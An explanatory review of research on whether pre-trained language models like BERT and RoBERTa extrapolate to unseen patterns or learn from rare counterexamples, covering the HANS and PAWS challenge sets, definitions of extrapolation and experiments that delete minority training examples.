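# Pre-training and unseen patterns: extrapolation versus learning from rare training examples

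## Fine-tuning, shortcuts and the test sets that expose them

Pre-training means training a neural network on a large body of ordinary text before training it on any particular task. A second, much shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, then adapts the network to one task using labelled examples. This two-step recipe spread through language processing from 2018 on, and networks trained this way make fewer mistakes than networks trained on the task alone. They also do better, though less reliably, on test sets that researchers built to catch networks relying on crude rules of thumb. One explanation is that pre-training on so much text lets a network handle kinds of sentences that its labelled examples never contained. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) rejected that explanation in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They made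 the more modest claim that pre-trained networks make better use of a few untypical labelled examples. Much of the dispute depends on how the training data and the tests were made.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

Most of the early evidence comes from two networks, BERT from Google and RoBERTa from Facebook. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pre-trained their network on two exercises that need no human labels, because the text itself contains the answers. In the main exercise, a program picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage at random and replaces 80% of those with a blank, and the network predicts the originals from the context on both sides. The program leaves the other chosen pieces unchanged or replaces them with random words, because blanks don't appear when the network is in use. In the other exercise, the network receives two stretches of text and predicts whether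 the second followed the first in the source, which is true half the time. The training text was about 16GB, with 800 million words from books and 2,500 million from English Wikipedia. BERT comes in a base size with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, inside the network) and a large size with 340 million.

Fine-tuning starts from the weights that pre-training produced. Devlin and colleagues added one new output layer for each task, then adjusted all the model's weights on the labelled examples. For tasks involving two sentences, they fed both in as one sequence so that the network could relate any word in one to any word in the other. Three passes over the training data were enough for the standard benchmarks, and every result in the paper could be reproduced in at most an hour on a single Google cloud processor. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights,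 so everything it learns about language has to come from the labelled examples.

RoBERTa keeps BERT's architecture but changes its training. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) concluded in *RoBERTa* that BERT was "significantly undertrained". They collected over 160GB of text from five English corpora, adding news articles, web pages and story-like text to BERT's books and Wikipedia. They also trained for longer, used bigger batches, dropped BERT's second exercise (next-sentence prediction), and chose new blanks each time a passage was repeated. A larger vocabulary adds about 15 million parameters to the base model and 20 million to the large one. Having ten times more text probably explains most of any gap between BERT and RoBERTa, but the other changes may also contribute.

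### Two tasks and their training sets

In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). For example, "The doctor mentioned the manager who ran" entails "The doctor mentioned the manager". The usual training set is MNLI, which has about 393,000 labelled pairs from several genres of English. BERT-base reaches 84.6% accuracy on MNLI's test pairs, and BERT-large reaches 86.7%. These figures are in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data.

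Paraphrase identification is the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The training set here is QQP, about 364,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora. "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?" are a paraphrase pair. The benchmark paper *GLUE* (2018) reports that 63% of QQP pairs are not paraphrases, so a system that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score 63%, while BERT scores about 90%.

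### Why word overlap pays

A model can earn a good part of both scores by counting shared words, so the scores are weaker evidence of understanding than they appear. Word overlap, the share of one sentence's words that also occur in the other, correlates with the positive label in both training sets. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) used a similar measure, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences combined. In MNLI, the average was 0.33 for entailment pairs and 0.22 for the rest. In QQP, it was 0.51 for paraphrases and 0.34 for non-paraphrases.

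The imbalance is modest on average but much larger among pairs with complete overlap, where word order matters most. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the MNLI pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. Of these, 2,158 fit the rule "full overlap means entailment" and 261 break it. A shortcut is a rule like this one, which predicts the label for most training examples but is not valid in general. A minority example is a training example whose label contradicts the shortcut.

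McCoy and colleagues suspect that such examples are scarce because of crowdsourcing itself, and would be scarce in any inference dataset made the same way. This is plausible, because paid workers wrote MNLI's hypotheses to fit a given premise. A worker who needs an entailed sentence can trim the premise, and one who needs a false sentence will more naturally add something new than reorder the same words. QQP, whose questions come from Quora's users, has the same gap for a different reason. Its non-paraphrases are mostly pairs of questions on related topics, and few of these pairs share nearly all their words.

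Training does little to correct the shortcut because it lowers the average error over all examples. A rule that is right nearly nine times in ten on full-overlap pairs reduces that error substantially, while a few hundred exceptions among 393,000 pairs have little effect on it. The ordinary test set does not reveal the problem either, because its pairs come from the same source and have the same imbalance. Finding out which rule a model has learned requires a challenge set, a test set built so that the shortcut gives wrong answers.

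### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built such a test set for inference, called HANS. It targets three versions of the overlap shortcut (they call them heuristics), each a special case of the one before. The pairs below are theirs.

| Version | Rule: the premise entails ... | Rule gives the right answer | Rule gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made of its words | The banker near the judge saw the actor → The banker saw the actor | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
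| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The artist and the student called the judge → The student called the judge | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its grammatical structure | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

The sentences come from templates, which are sentence frames with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. Each version of the shortcut has ten templates, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it fails. A program filled each template 1,000 times, producing 10,000 pairs per version and 30,000 in all. The examples for a broad version never fall under a narrower one, so the three parts of the test do not overlap. McCoy and colleagues chose the vocabulary so that any noun could sensibly be the subject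 or object of the verbs. Otherwise a model could reject "The book read the student" as implausible without comparing it to the premise. Where an example depended on how a particular verb behaves, they used only verbs that occur in MNLI at least 50 times in each construction the example needs.

HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and an answer of "contradiction" or "neutral" counts as non-entailment. Half the pairs are entailments. A model that strictly follows the shortcut answers "entailment" for every pair and therefore scores exactly 50%, while random guessing scores about 50%. Because the overall score cannot distinguish the two, the results are best read separately for each label.

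In 2019 McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Three had no pre-training of BERT's kind: the Decomposable Attention model, which ignores word order; ESIM, which reads the words in sequence; and SPINN, which uses a grammatical parse. The fourth was BERT-base. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment pairs | Non-entailment: lexical overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
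|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Every model is close to perfect on pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, but nine of the twelve scores are under 10% on pairs where it gives the wrong one. Random guessing would get half of those pairs right, so errors this consistent suggest that the models are following a rule.

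BERT scored 16% on lexical overlap overall, but its accuracy varied widely by sentence type. It correctly rejected 39% of the conjunction pairs, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on passives and on plain swaps of subject and object ("The judge called the lawyer", "The lawyer called the judge"). Its results on the constituent pairs were also uneven. In a sentence with "if" or "unless", neither clause has to be true. BERT correctly rejected the inference that the clause after "if" or "unless" was true about half the time, but it never rejected the same inference about the main clause. This looks more like a shortcut with some exceptions than an understanding of who did what to whom.

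McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failures on HANS mostly to the training data, not the network. Earlier work had shown BERT doing well at matching verbs to their subjects, which takes some ability to tell a subject from an object, and a short fine-tuning on MNLI is unlikely to have erased that ability. They also tested this directly by adding 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, and training again. BERT then scored 100% on all parts of HANS. The network could therefore use the difference between subject and object, but few MNLI examples had required it to.

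This result might only mean that BERT had memorized thirty templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out of the added pairs. BERT still got every subject-object swap right when those were left out. It got none of the non-entailed passives right when those were left out, and none of the entailed passives right when only those were left out. In each case, the passives still in the training data all had the opposite label, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut about passives. Training on some counterexamples therefore helped with similar patterns, but not reliably.

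HANS is harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers averaged 76% on a sample of it, and three linguists averaged 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on entailment pairs (75%) and non-entailment pairs (77%), so the overlap shortcut does not explain their errors.

### PAWS

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS*, the corresponding challenge set for paraphrases. They wanted pairs that share every word but differ in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", and they made them in two ways.

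The first is word swapping. A program tags each word of a real sentence by its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organization. It then reorders the words, putting each one only where a word of the same kind stood. A language model scores how natural the results sound, and the program keeps the best one if its score is not much below the original's. Human annotators then corrected or threw out the ungrammatical sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair was a paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least four of the five agreed. A typical pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?"

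Because English depends heavily on word order, swapping words mostly produces non-paraphrases. To balance the labels, Zhang and colleagues added back-translation, in which software translates a sentence into German and back, usually keeping the meaning but moving or replacing some words. They used it only for Wikipedia sentences because their systems translated Quora questions poorly. The Quora part of PAWS, which accompanies QQP, therefore contains only word swaps, and its labels stayed unbalanced.

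The Quora part has 677 test pairs. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) reports that 28.2% of them, or about 191, are paraphrases. A model that relies on the overlap shortcut would always answer "paraphrase" on pairs like these and score 28.2%. A model that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score 71.8% without understanding the pairs any better. On HANS, either constant answer scores 50%, so the same accuracy means different things on the two sets.

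The first results were poor against those baselines. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on QQP, and it scored 90.5% on QQP and 33.5% on PAWS. If it accepted all 191 true paraphrases in PAWS, it rejected only about 36 of the 486 false ones. A simple model that compares word counts scored 29.0% on PAWS, almost exactly the score the shortcut gives. None of the six models they tested reached 40% on PAWS.

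As with HANS, the right training examples changed the outcome. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to QQP raised BERT's PAWS score to 85.0% without lowering its QQP score, while the word-counting model stayed at 30.0%. DIIN, a much smaller network in which only the word vectors were pre-trained, rose from 32.8% to 83.8%. BERT's extensive pre-training seems to add little on this test when counterexamples are plentiful, so any large advantage would have to appear when they are few or absent.

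### Two explanations

Tu and colleagues report that by 2020 BERT and RoBERTa, after longer fine-tuning on MNLI alone, scored well above 50% on HANS, while models trained from scratch stayed at 50%. The gains on PAWS were slight. Accuracy on a challenge set (challenge accuracy) had risen even though nobody had added HANS-style pairs to the training data, so the question is what pre-training contributed.

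One possible answer is that the network extrapolates from pre-training to a pattern missing from its fine-tuning data. Pre-training on billions of words may teach it enough about subjects, objects and clauses to classify "The doctors visited the lawyer" as not entailing "The lawyer visited the doctors", even if every fine-tuning pair with high word overlap was an entailment.

The other explanation is that pre-trained networks learn from rare training examples rather than extrapolating to unseen patterns. MNLI and QQP each contain a few hundred minority examples, where the shortcut fails as it does in the challenge sets. A network trained from scratch cannot learn much from so few. A pre-trained network already represents the relevant grammar, so it may need only those few to learn when the shortcut fails. If so, removing those examples before fine-tuning should eliminate its success on HANS.

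## What makes a pattern unseen

Whether a network has extrapolated depends on what counts as already seen, which researchers decide in at least three ways. Some ask where a test example lies in space relative to the training examples. Others ask whether the source of the training data could have produced it. Tu and colleagues ask whether the training set contains any examples of its kind. These criteria can give different answers for the same sentence pair, such as one of the simplest in HANS, "The doctors visited the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer visited the doctors", where the correct label is non-entailment.

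### Inside or outside the convex hull

In everyday use, interpolating means estimating a value between known points, and extrapolating means going past them. The usual extension to many dimensions uses the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. For points on a line, the hull runs from the smallest to the largest. For points on a page, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A model interpolates when a test point lies inside the hull and extrapolates when it lies outside. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) adopts this definition, noting that others had used the words this way without defining them.

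Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that by this definition models almost never interpolate. They start from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point from the same ball almost surely lands inside the hull of the N points if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost surely outside if N is below it. In 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. A training set the size of MNLI (393,000 pairs) would fall below the threshold from about 49 dimensions on. These figures are rough because the theorem describes a limit, but the reason behind them is general: in high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface, so new points tend to land near the edge.

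Real data behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues represented each image by the 512 numbers that a pre-trained image network computes for it, then kept a few of those numbers, chosen at random. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, lay inside the hull of the training images. That share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30. They concluded that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. Since image networks do very well on such data, they also concluded that being outside the hull doesn't indicate that a model will fail.

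Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that this counts too many dimensions. Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks, each with 128 units in the last layer before the decision, to recognize handwritten digits and small photos. A second network then compressed the activity of those units into a few numbers and rebuilt it from them. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the rebuilt activity to give the same accuracy as the original. In this compressed space, most test images did lie inside the hull of the training images.

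The two findings are compatible. Suppose two training points lie at the ends of an arc and a test point lies halfway along it. The test point is between them along the arc, but not on the straight line that joins them. Balestriero and colleagues measured betweenness along straight lines in the full space, while Bonnasse-Gahot first flattened the arc. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being inside the hull hardly matters for accuracy. When each image was represented by 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, but distance to the nearest training image predicted correct answers much better than being inside did.

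Neither result settles whether BERT extrapolates on HANS. Both concern images, and a sentence pair has no position in space until someone chooses how to turn it into numbers. One way is to give each word position its own block of numbers, with a 1 for the word in that position and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary. No sentence pair is then a weighted average of different pairs, so the doctors-and-lawyer pair lies outside the hull, but so does every ordinary MNLI test pair that does not repeat a training pair word for word. Another way is to count words regardless of order. The two sentences in the doctors-and-lawyer pair then have identical counts, so the pair has the same position as "The doctors visited the lawyer" paired with itself, which is an entailment.

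The last layer of a fine-tuned BERT is not clearly a better choice, because its geometry reflects whatever rule the network has learned. In 2019, BERT answered "entailment" on every plain swap of subject and object, so it presumably placed these pairs among the entailments, perhaps well inside the hull. The hull also doesn't depend on labels. Deleting a few hundred minority examples from MNLI would hardly change it, yet the two explanations imply different effects from that deletion.

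### What the training source could have produced

A second definition uses the support of the training distribution, which is the set of inputs that distribution can produce. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) call a distribution shift in-support if every test input could reasonably have come from the training distribution, and out-of-support if some could not.

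Their example is a network that tells cats from dogs in photos. In its training data, 90% of the cats are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, so the network probably learns to rely partly on the setting. If the test photos reverse these proportions, the network will do badly, but the shift is in-support, because the training data already included some outdoor cats and indoor dogs. If all the training photos were taken during the day and the test photos were taken at night, the shift is out-of-support.

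HANS looks much like the reversed cats and dogs, with word overlap in place of the setting. By McCoy and colleagues' count, about one in nine of MNLI's full-overlap pairs is a non-entailment, which is close to the one outdoor photo in ten that shows a cat if cats and dogs are equally common. They also found a natural MNLI example similar to the doctors and the lawyer. Its premise is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and its hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency", which reverses the relation using almost the same words. A crowd worker who saw "The doctors visited the lawyer" could easily have written "The lawyer visited the doctors" as a sentence that doesn't follow from it, so on this reading the pair is in-support.

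The answer depends on how "reasonably" is read. If any chance of appearing in MNLI counts, almost nothing is out-of-support, because almost any English sentence could appear there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues wanted a usable test for images, so they trained a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs and counted the test inputs that looked like training data as in-support. A similar classifier would probably recognize HANS easily, because its sentences come from templates and reuse a small set of occupations and verbs. It would then count the doctors-and-lawyer pair as out-of-support because of its style, although the dispute is about word order.

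Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that purely in-support shifts are hard to find outside the laboratory. HANS is probably mixed too, because its style is unfamiliar while its combination of overlap and label is rare but not new. Its classification matters because Cohen-Wang and colleagues conclude that pre-training helps with out-of-support shifts but not with in-support ones, nearly the opposite of what Tu and colleagues concluded.

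### Groups of similar examples

Tu and colleagues use a looser definition. They define a group as a set of examples with similar patterns, such as high word overlap and the label "non-entailment", so membership depends on the label as well as the input. A pattern counts as seen if the training set has even a few examples from its group. The doctors-and-lawyer pair has full overlap and is a non-entailment, and MNLI contains several hundred such pairs, so its pattern counts as seen.

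This definition also has a hull behind it, built from groups instead of single examples. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes methods that prepare a model for any mixture of its training groups. If a test set mixes the groups with weights λ₁ to λₘ, which add up to 1, and the model's average error on group i is Rᵢ, then

test error = λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂ + … + λₘRₘ.

A model's total error on a mixture of groups can never be higher than its error on the worst group, so a model that does well on every group also does well on every mixture. The paper calls this risk interpolation.

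HANS is a mixture of this kind, half full-overlap entailments and half full-overlap non-entailments. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and found that it classified 98.5% of the HANS entailments and 29.3% of the non-entailments correctly. Since the two halves are weighted equally, the overall accuracy is 63.9%. As long as MNLI contains both groups, moving to HANS only changes their weights. If the full-overlap non-entailments were removed from MNLI, HANS would no longer be a mixture of MNLI's groups.

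The argument assumes that members of a group are alike wherever they come from. Rajaee and colleagues cast doubt on this by testing the same kind of fine-tuned networks on SNLI, an older inference dataset that crowd workers wrote in the same way as MNLI. BERT got 13.3% of SNLI's full-overlap non-entailments right, less than half its score on the corresponding HANS pairs. RoBERTa got 17.6% on SNLI and 48.2% on HANS. Natural and template-made examples can therefore differ greatly in difficulty even when they have the same overlap and label.

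Rajaee and colleagues also show that results depend heavily on the overlap threshold used to define a group. On SNLI non-entailments with an overlap of at least 80% but less than 100%, BERT was right 83.0% of the time and RoBERTa 92.7%. The bias toward "entailment" that HANS exposes seems to exist only at full overlap, where there is no new word to indicate the answer. Tu and colleagues require full overlap when they count minority examples, but include everything from 80% up when they plot how quickly BERT learns them. The wider group probably contains many examples that were never difficult for a model using the shortcut.

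### Counting the minority examples

A group counts as seen if the training data contain some of its members, so it matters how many they contain. McCoy and colleagues found 261 in MNLI, but Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailments in which every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise, although that sounds like the same rule.

Researchers can also find minority examples without a rule about overlap. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues track a network during training and select the examples it never gets right and those it gets right once but later gets wrong. Rajaee and colleagues did this with a simple network that averages word vectors, ignoring word order, and collected about 66,000 MNLI examples.

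| Rule for picking minority examples | Number in MNLI | Does the doctors-and-lawyer pair fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A network blind to word order never learns it, or forgets it (Rajaee and colleagues) | about 66,000 | Very probably |
| Non-entailment, all hypothesis words in the premise (Tu and colleagues) | 727 | Yes |
| Contradicts the lexical overlap version (McCoy and colleagues) | 261 | Yes |
| The same, leaving out pairs with a negation in the premise only | 128 | Yes |
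| Contradicts the subsequence version | 72 | No |
| Contradicts the constituent version | 58 | No |

Tu and colleagues do not explain why their count of 727 is so much larger than the earlier 261. McCoy and colleagues' counts are nested, so subtracting 72 from 261 leaves 189 pairs whose hypothesis is not an unbroken run of words from the premise. Tu and colleagues report that 85% of their examples, or about 618, belong to the lexical overlap category. If they kept the three categories separate, as HANS does, this category accounts for about 429 of the 466 extra examples. The two counts would then be fairly close for unbroken runs and differ mostly for pairs that skip or reorder words.

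McCoy and colleagues' list includes the pair about accuracy and consistency, which matches only if "Accuracy" and "accuracy" count as the same word, so capital letters don't explain why they found fewer pairs. Contractions may explain it. Software for language processing often splits "don't" into "do" and "n't", and "I do care" then consists entirely of words from "I don't care". This would add pairs that skip a word, where the gap is largest, but it is only a guess.

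Tu and colleagues give inconsistent counts for QQP. In one place they report 247 non-paraphrase pairs that have the same bag of words, and in another they remove 228 non-paraphrases with 100% overlap. Two questions made of the same words must overlap completely, so the second number should be at least as large as the first. They may have used the terms loosely or counted repeated words differently, but they don't explain the difference, and the journal version also contains both numbers. A difference of 19 pairs in 364,000 is unlikely to affect their argument.

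The exact total matters less than what a network can learn from the MNLI examples. Of the 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a network could handle these by learning that such a negation means "contradiction", without learning anything about word order. That rule would be useless on HANS, where no template depends on the word "not". The coverage is also very uneven. HANS leaves complete phrases and clauses out of its subsequence part, so only 14 of the MNLI examples (72 minus 58) correspond to that part. HANS has 5,000 non-entailment pairs for the same pattern.

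Defining patterns more narrowly makes more of the test unseen. If each template is its own pattern, BERT extrapolated when it correctly classified the subject-object swaps that McCoy and colleagues had left out of the pairs they added to the training data. By Tu and colleagues' definition, it learned from minority examples, because the training data included thousands of other non-entailment pairs with full word overlap.

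ESIM and SPINN also scored 100% on the swaps, so this result did not require BERT's pre-training. The result also doesn't show that the networks understood who visited whom, because a network that had learned to reject most reordered sentences would do well on the swaps too. Such a network would do badly on entailments that change the word order, such as "The athlete who the judges saw called the manager" followed by "The judges saw the athlete". The same run left out a template for these entailments, and BERT got only 20% of them right.

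### Unseen in fine-tuning and unseen anywhere

All these counts cover the fine-tuning data, but BERT was pre-trained on billions of words before fine-tuning. That text must include many sentences in which one person visits another, and some in which the visit goes the other way. It may also include remarks such as "the doctors visited the lawyer, not the other way round", which come close to stating the inference. However, ordinary text does not come with MNLI's labels.

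A network could therefore handle a pattern that is absent from its fine-tuning data but present in its pre-training text. If BERT rejected the doctors-and-lawyer pair after fine-tuning on data with no minority examples, it would have extrapolated in the sense that Tu and colleagues deny. Showing that the pattern was entirely new to BERT would also require searching the pre-training text.

The shortcut seems to come from fine-tuning. Rajaee and colleagues turned inference into a fill-in-the-blank exercise like the one BERT was pre-trained on, and found that BERT favoured neither label before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on a few labelled examples, it began to favour "entailment". Balancing the overlap in those examples partly prevented this.

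A pattern may also appear in one stage of fine-tuning but not in another. Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI, then raised its accuracy on HANS by fine-tuning it again on the 66,000 hard examples. Leaving the full-overlap non-entailments out of the second round made little difference, which they took as a reason to reconsider how such networks extrapolate to patterns unseen in training. However, the first round had already included those examples, so the result does not show that they are unnecessary.

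The other ambiguity is whether the input itself is new or a familiar kind of input appears with a new label. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses the standard terms covariate shift, for a change in the mix of inputs, and concept shift, for a change in the relation between input and label. For complete sentence pairs, the move from MNLI to HANS is essentially a covariate shift, because the correct label for the doctors-and-lawyer pair is the same in both. If one looks only at overlap, the relation between input and label also changes, because full overlap usually goes with entailment in MNLI but only half the time in HANS.

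Removing the minority examples from MNLI therefore removes a kind of input if inputs are classified by grammar, since a sentence with its subject and object swapped rarely follows from the original. If they are classified by overlap, the removal takes away only a pairing of input and label, because the 2,158 full-overlap entailments stay in the training set. Every remaining full-overlap pair supports the shortcut, so a network that answers "entailment" for the sentence pair about the doctors and the lawyer is following a rule with no exceptions in its fine-tuning data.

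## The experiment that removed the counterexamples

Before Tu and colleagues deleted the minority examples from the training data, they measured how much pre-training helps when those examples are included. They compared five models: the base and large sizes of BERT and RoBERTa, and a copy of BERT-base that started from random weights.

They fine-tuned each model for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of the usual three or four, and kept the version with the highest in-distribution accuracy, so HANS and PAWS did not influence this choice. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which change details such as the starting weights of the output layer. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation over the five runs in brackets for the two challenge sets.

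| Model | MNLI | QQP | HANS | PAWS (Quora part) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | 67.9 | 83.0 | 49.9 (0.2) | 40.6 (1.9) |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 90.8 | 62.5 (3.4) | 36.1 (0.8) |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 91.3 | 71.4 (0.6) | 40.1 (1.8) |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4 | 91.5 | 74.1 (0.9) | 42.6 (1.9) |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 89.0 | 77.1 (1.6) | 39.5 (4.8) |

On HANS, the model trained from scratch scored the same as a model that always answers "entailment". All four pre-trained models did better, and both a larger network and more pre-training text seem to have helped. But half the pairs are entailments that the shortcut gets right, so the overall scores overstate how well the models handle the other half. If a model gets nearly all the entailments right, its accuracy on the other half is about twice its overall score minus 100, which is about 25% for BERT-base and 54% for RoBERTa-large.

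*Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), by the study's last author, later reported separate scores for the two labels. RoBERTa-large, the best model in the study, got only 56.2% of the non-entailments right, close to the estimate. BERT-base got 12.9% right, though its results vary a lot from one experiment to another.

The model trained from scratch was also 17 points worse than BERT-base on ordinary MNLI pairs, so part of the gap on HANS might arise because it is a weaker model in general. An earlier result for ESIM suggests that general accuracy does not explain the whole gap. ESIM, which did not have BERT's kind of pre-training, scored 78.1% on MNLI, ten points above the model trained from scratch, but only 49.1% on HANS.

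On PAWS, pre-training brought no clear benefit. BERT-base did worse than the same network trained from scratch, and RoBERTa-base beat that network by only two points, about one standard deviation. The from-scratch score of 40.6% does not necessarily reflect any skill with word order. Always answering "paraphrase" scores 28.2% on this test and guessing scores about 50%, so a weak model that departs from the shortcut at random will gain points. Tu and colleagues explain the poor results by arguing that PAWS is harder to learn than HANS, so QQP's few minority examples are not enough.

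### Deleting pairs from MNLI

To find out where the gains on HANS came from, Tu and colleagues deleted the non-entailment pairs in MNLI that had the highest share of hypothesis words also occurring in the premise. They then fine-tuned the pre-trained models on the rest of MNLI and tested them on HANS. They repeated this with increasingly large deletions. For comparison, they also deleted the same numbers of training pairs at random.

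Random deletion barely changed accuracy on HANS. Deleting the high-overlap non-entailments lowered accuracy significantly for all four pre-trained models, and it fell further as more of them were removed. At the largest deletion, most of the models were close to 50%, no better than a model trained from scratch. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the others.

In the journal version, Tu and colleagues report the near-chance result at "6.4% of counterexamples removed", but the percentage almost certainly refers to the whole training set. The largest deletion would then have removed about 25,000 pairs, some 35 times the number of full-overlap non-entailments. The caption of their graph mentions a small fraction of training data, and He's slides reproduce the graph with the horizontal axis labelled "% training data removed". If the percentage referred to the 727 full-overlap non-entailments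 instead, the deletion would have removed only about 47 of the 393,000 training pairs, and it would be very surprising if that had such an effect.

The graph has measurements at four deletion sizes. The last two columns below are estimates of how many of the 727 full-overlap non-entailments would remain at each size.

| Share of MNLI deleted | Pairs deleted | Left after deleting by overlap | Left after deleting at random |
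|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 390 | about 330 | about 726 |
| 0.4% | about 1,570 | 0 | about 724 |
| 1.6% | about 6,280 | 0 | about 715 |
| 6.4% | about 25,100 | 0 | about 680 |

The 727 pairs make up just under 0.2% of MNLI, which falls between the first two measurements, so the graph has no point for the most interesting case, where only these pairs are removed. Tu and colleagues describe the curves in words and give no exact accuracies for the neighbouring points.

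This matters because the other 24,000 or so pairs are a different kind of example. Rajaee and colleagues found at least 6,350 non-entailments in MNLI with an overlap of 80% or more, so even deleting 6,280 pairs probably removed only pairs above that level. They give an example from SNLI in which the premise is "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" and the hypothesis changes "men" to "women". BERT gets most pairs like this right.

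These pairs are still evidence against the rule that high overlap means entailment, and deleting them makes the rule hold over a wider range of pairs. The fall to about 50% is the effect of removing much of the evidence against the rule, so it doesn't show that the 727 full-overlap pairs alone had accounted for the network's success.

### Larger and smaller deletions

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, carried out a much larger deletion with RoBERTa-large. They chose which pairs to delete by clustering rather than by measuring overlap. A fine-tuned RoBERTa-base turned each training pair into a vector (a list of numbers), and a clustering method used these vectors to sort the pairs into ten groups of similar pairs. They then deleted every pair whose label differed from the most common label in its group. In MNLI this removed 21% of the training data, or about 82,000 pairs.

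RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the HANS non-entailments then fell from 56.5% to 2.9%. Deleting equally many pairs at random lowered it only to 55.7%. Accuracy on the entailments stayed at 99.8% throughout. Models trained on data reduced in this way, or by two similar methods, still averaged 88.4% on ordinary MNLI pairs, compared with 90.4% for the full training set, so the drop on HANS was not due to a general failure to learn the task.

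The model's overall HANS score after the deletion was 51.4%, which is near chance, but the separate scores show that it was answering "entailment" to almost every pair rather than guessing. The experiment is strong evidence that RoBERTa-large depends on counterexamples of some kind, but weaker evidence about which ones, since 82,000 pairs must include much besides sentences like those in HANS.

In the second round of fine-tuning, on 66,000 hard examples, Rajaee and colleagues came closer to deleting only the full-overlap non-entailments. They counted 782 such pairs among these examples alone, more than Tu and colleagues found in all of MNLI, so the two teams probably split or matched words differently. The table gives accuracy on the HANS non-entailments.

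| Second round of fine-tuning | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| All 66,000 hard examples | 55.9 | 69.7 |
| Without the 782 at full overlap | 50.3 | 66.1 |
| Without the 6,350 at 80% overlap or more | 51.1 | 60.8 |

Most of the improvement remained after both deletions, though the models had already trained on the deleted pairs in the first round. This suggests that a network can become less reliant on overlap by training on examples without unusual overlap. If so, deleting the pairs that look most like HANS would remove only part of what a network learns from.

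### Deleting pairs from QQP

The second deletion by Tu and colleagues concerned paraphrases and used multi-task learning, which trains one network on several datasets at once. The datasets share the pre-trained network, but each has its own output layer, and training reduces the sum of their average errors. The dataset of interest is called the target, and the others are auxiliary. Related tasks are meant to improve the shared network so that it needs fewer examples of any one pattern in the target.

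When MNLI was the target, Tu and colleagues used SNLI, QQP and PAWS as auxiliary datasets. When QQP was the target, they used MNLI, SNLI and HANS. They never trained a model on the challenge set they were testing it on, but they did train it on the other task's challenge set. Accuracy changed by a point or less on ordinary MNLI and QQP pairs, and by more on the challenge sets.

| Model and training | HANS | PAWS (Quora part) | PAWS (Wikipedia part) |
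|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, one task | 62.5 | 36.1 | 46.9 |
| BERT-base, multi-task | 68.2 | 45.9 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-base, one task | 74.1 | 42.6 | 49.6 |
| RoBERTa-base, multi-task | 72.8 | 51.7 | 57.7 |

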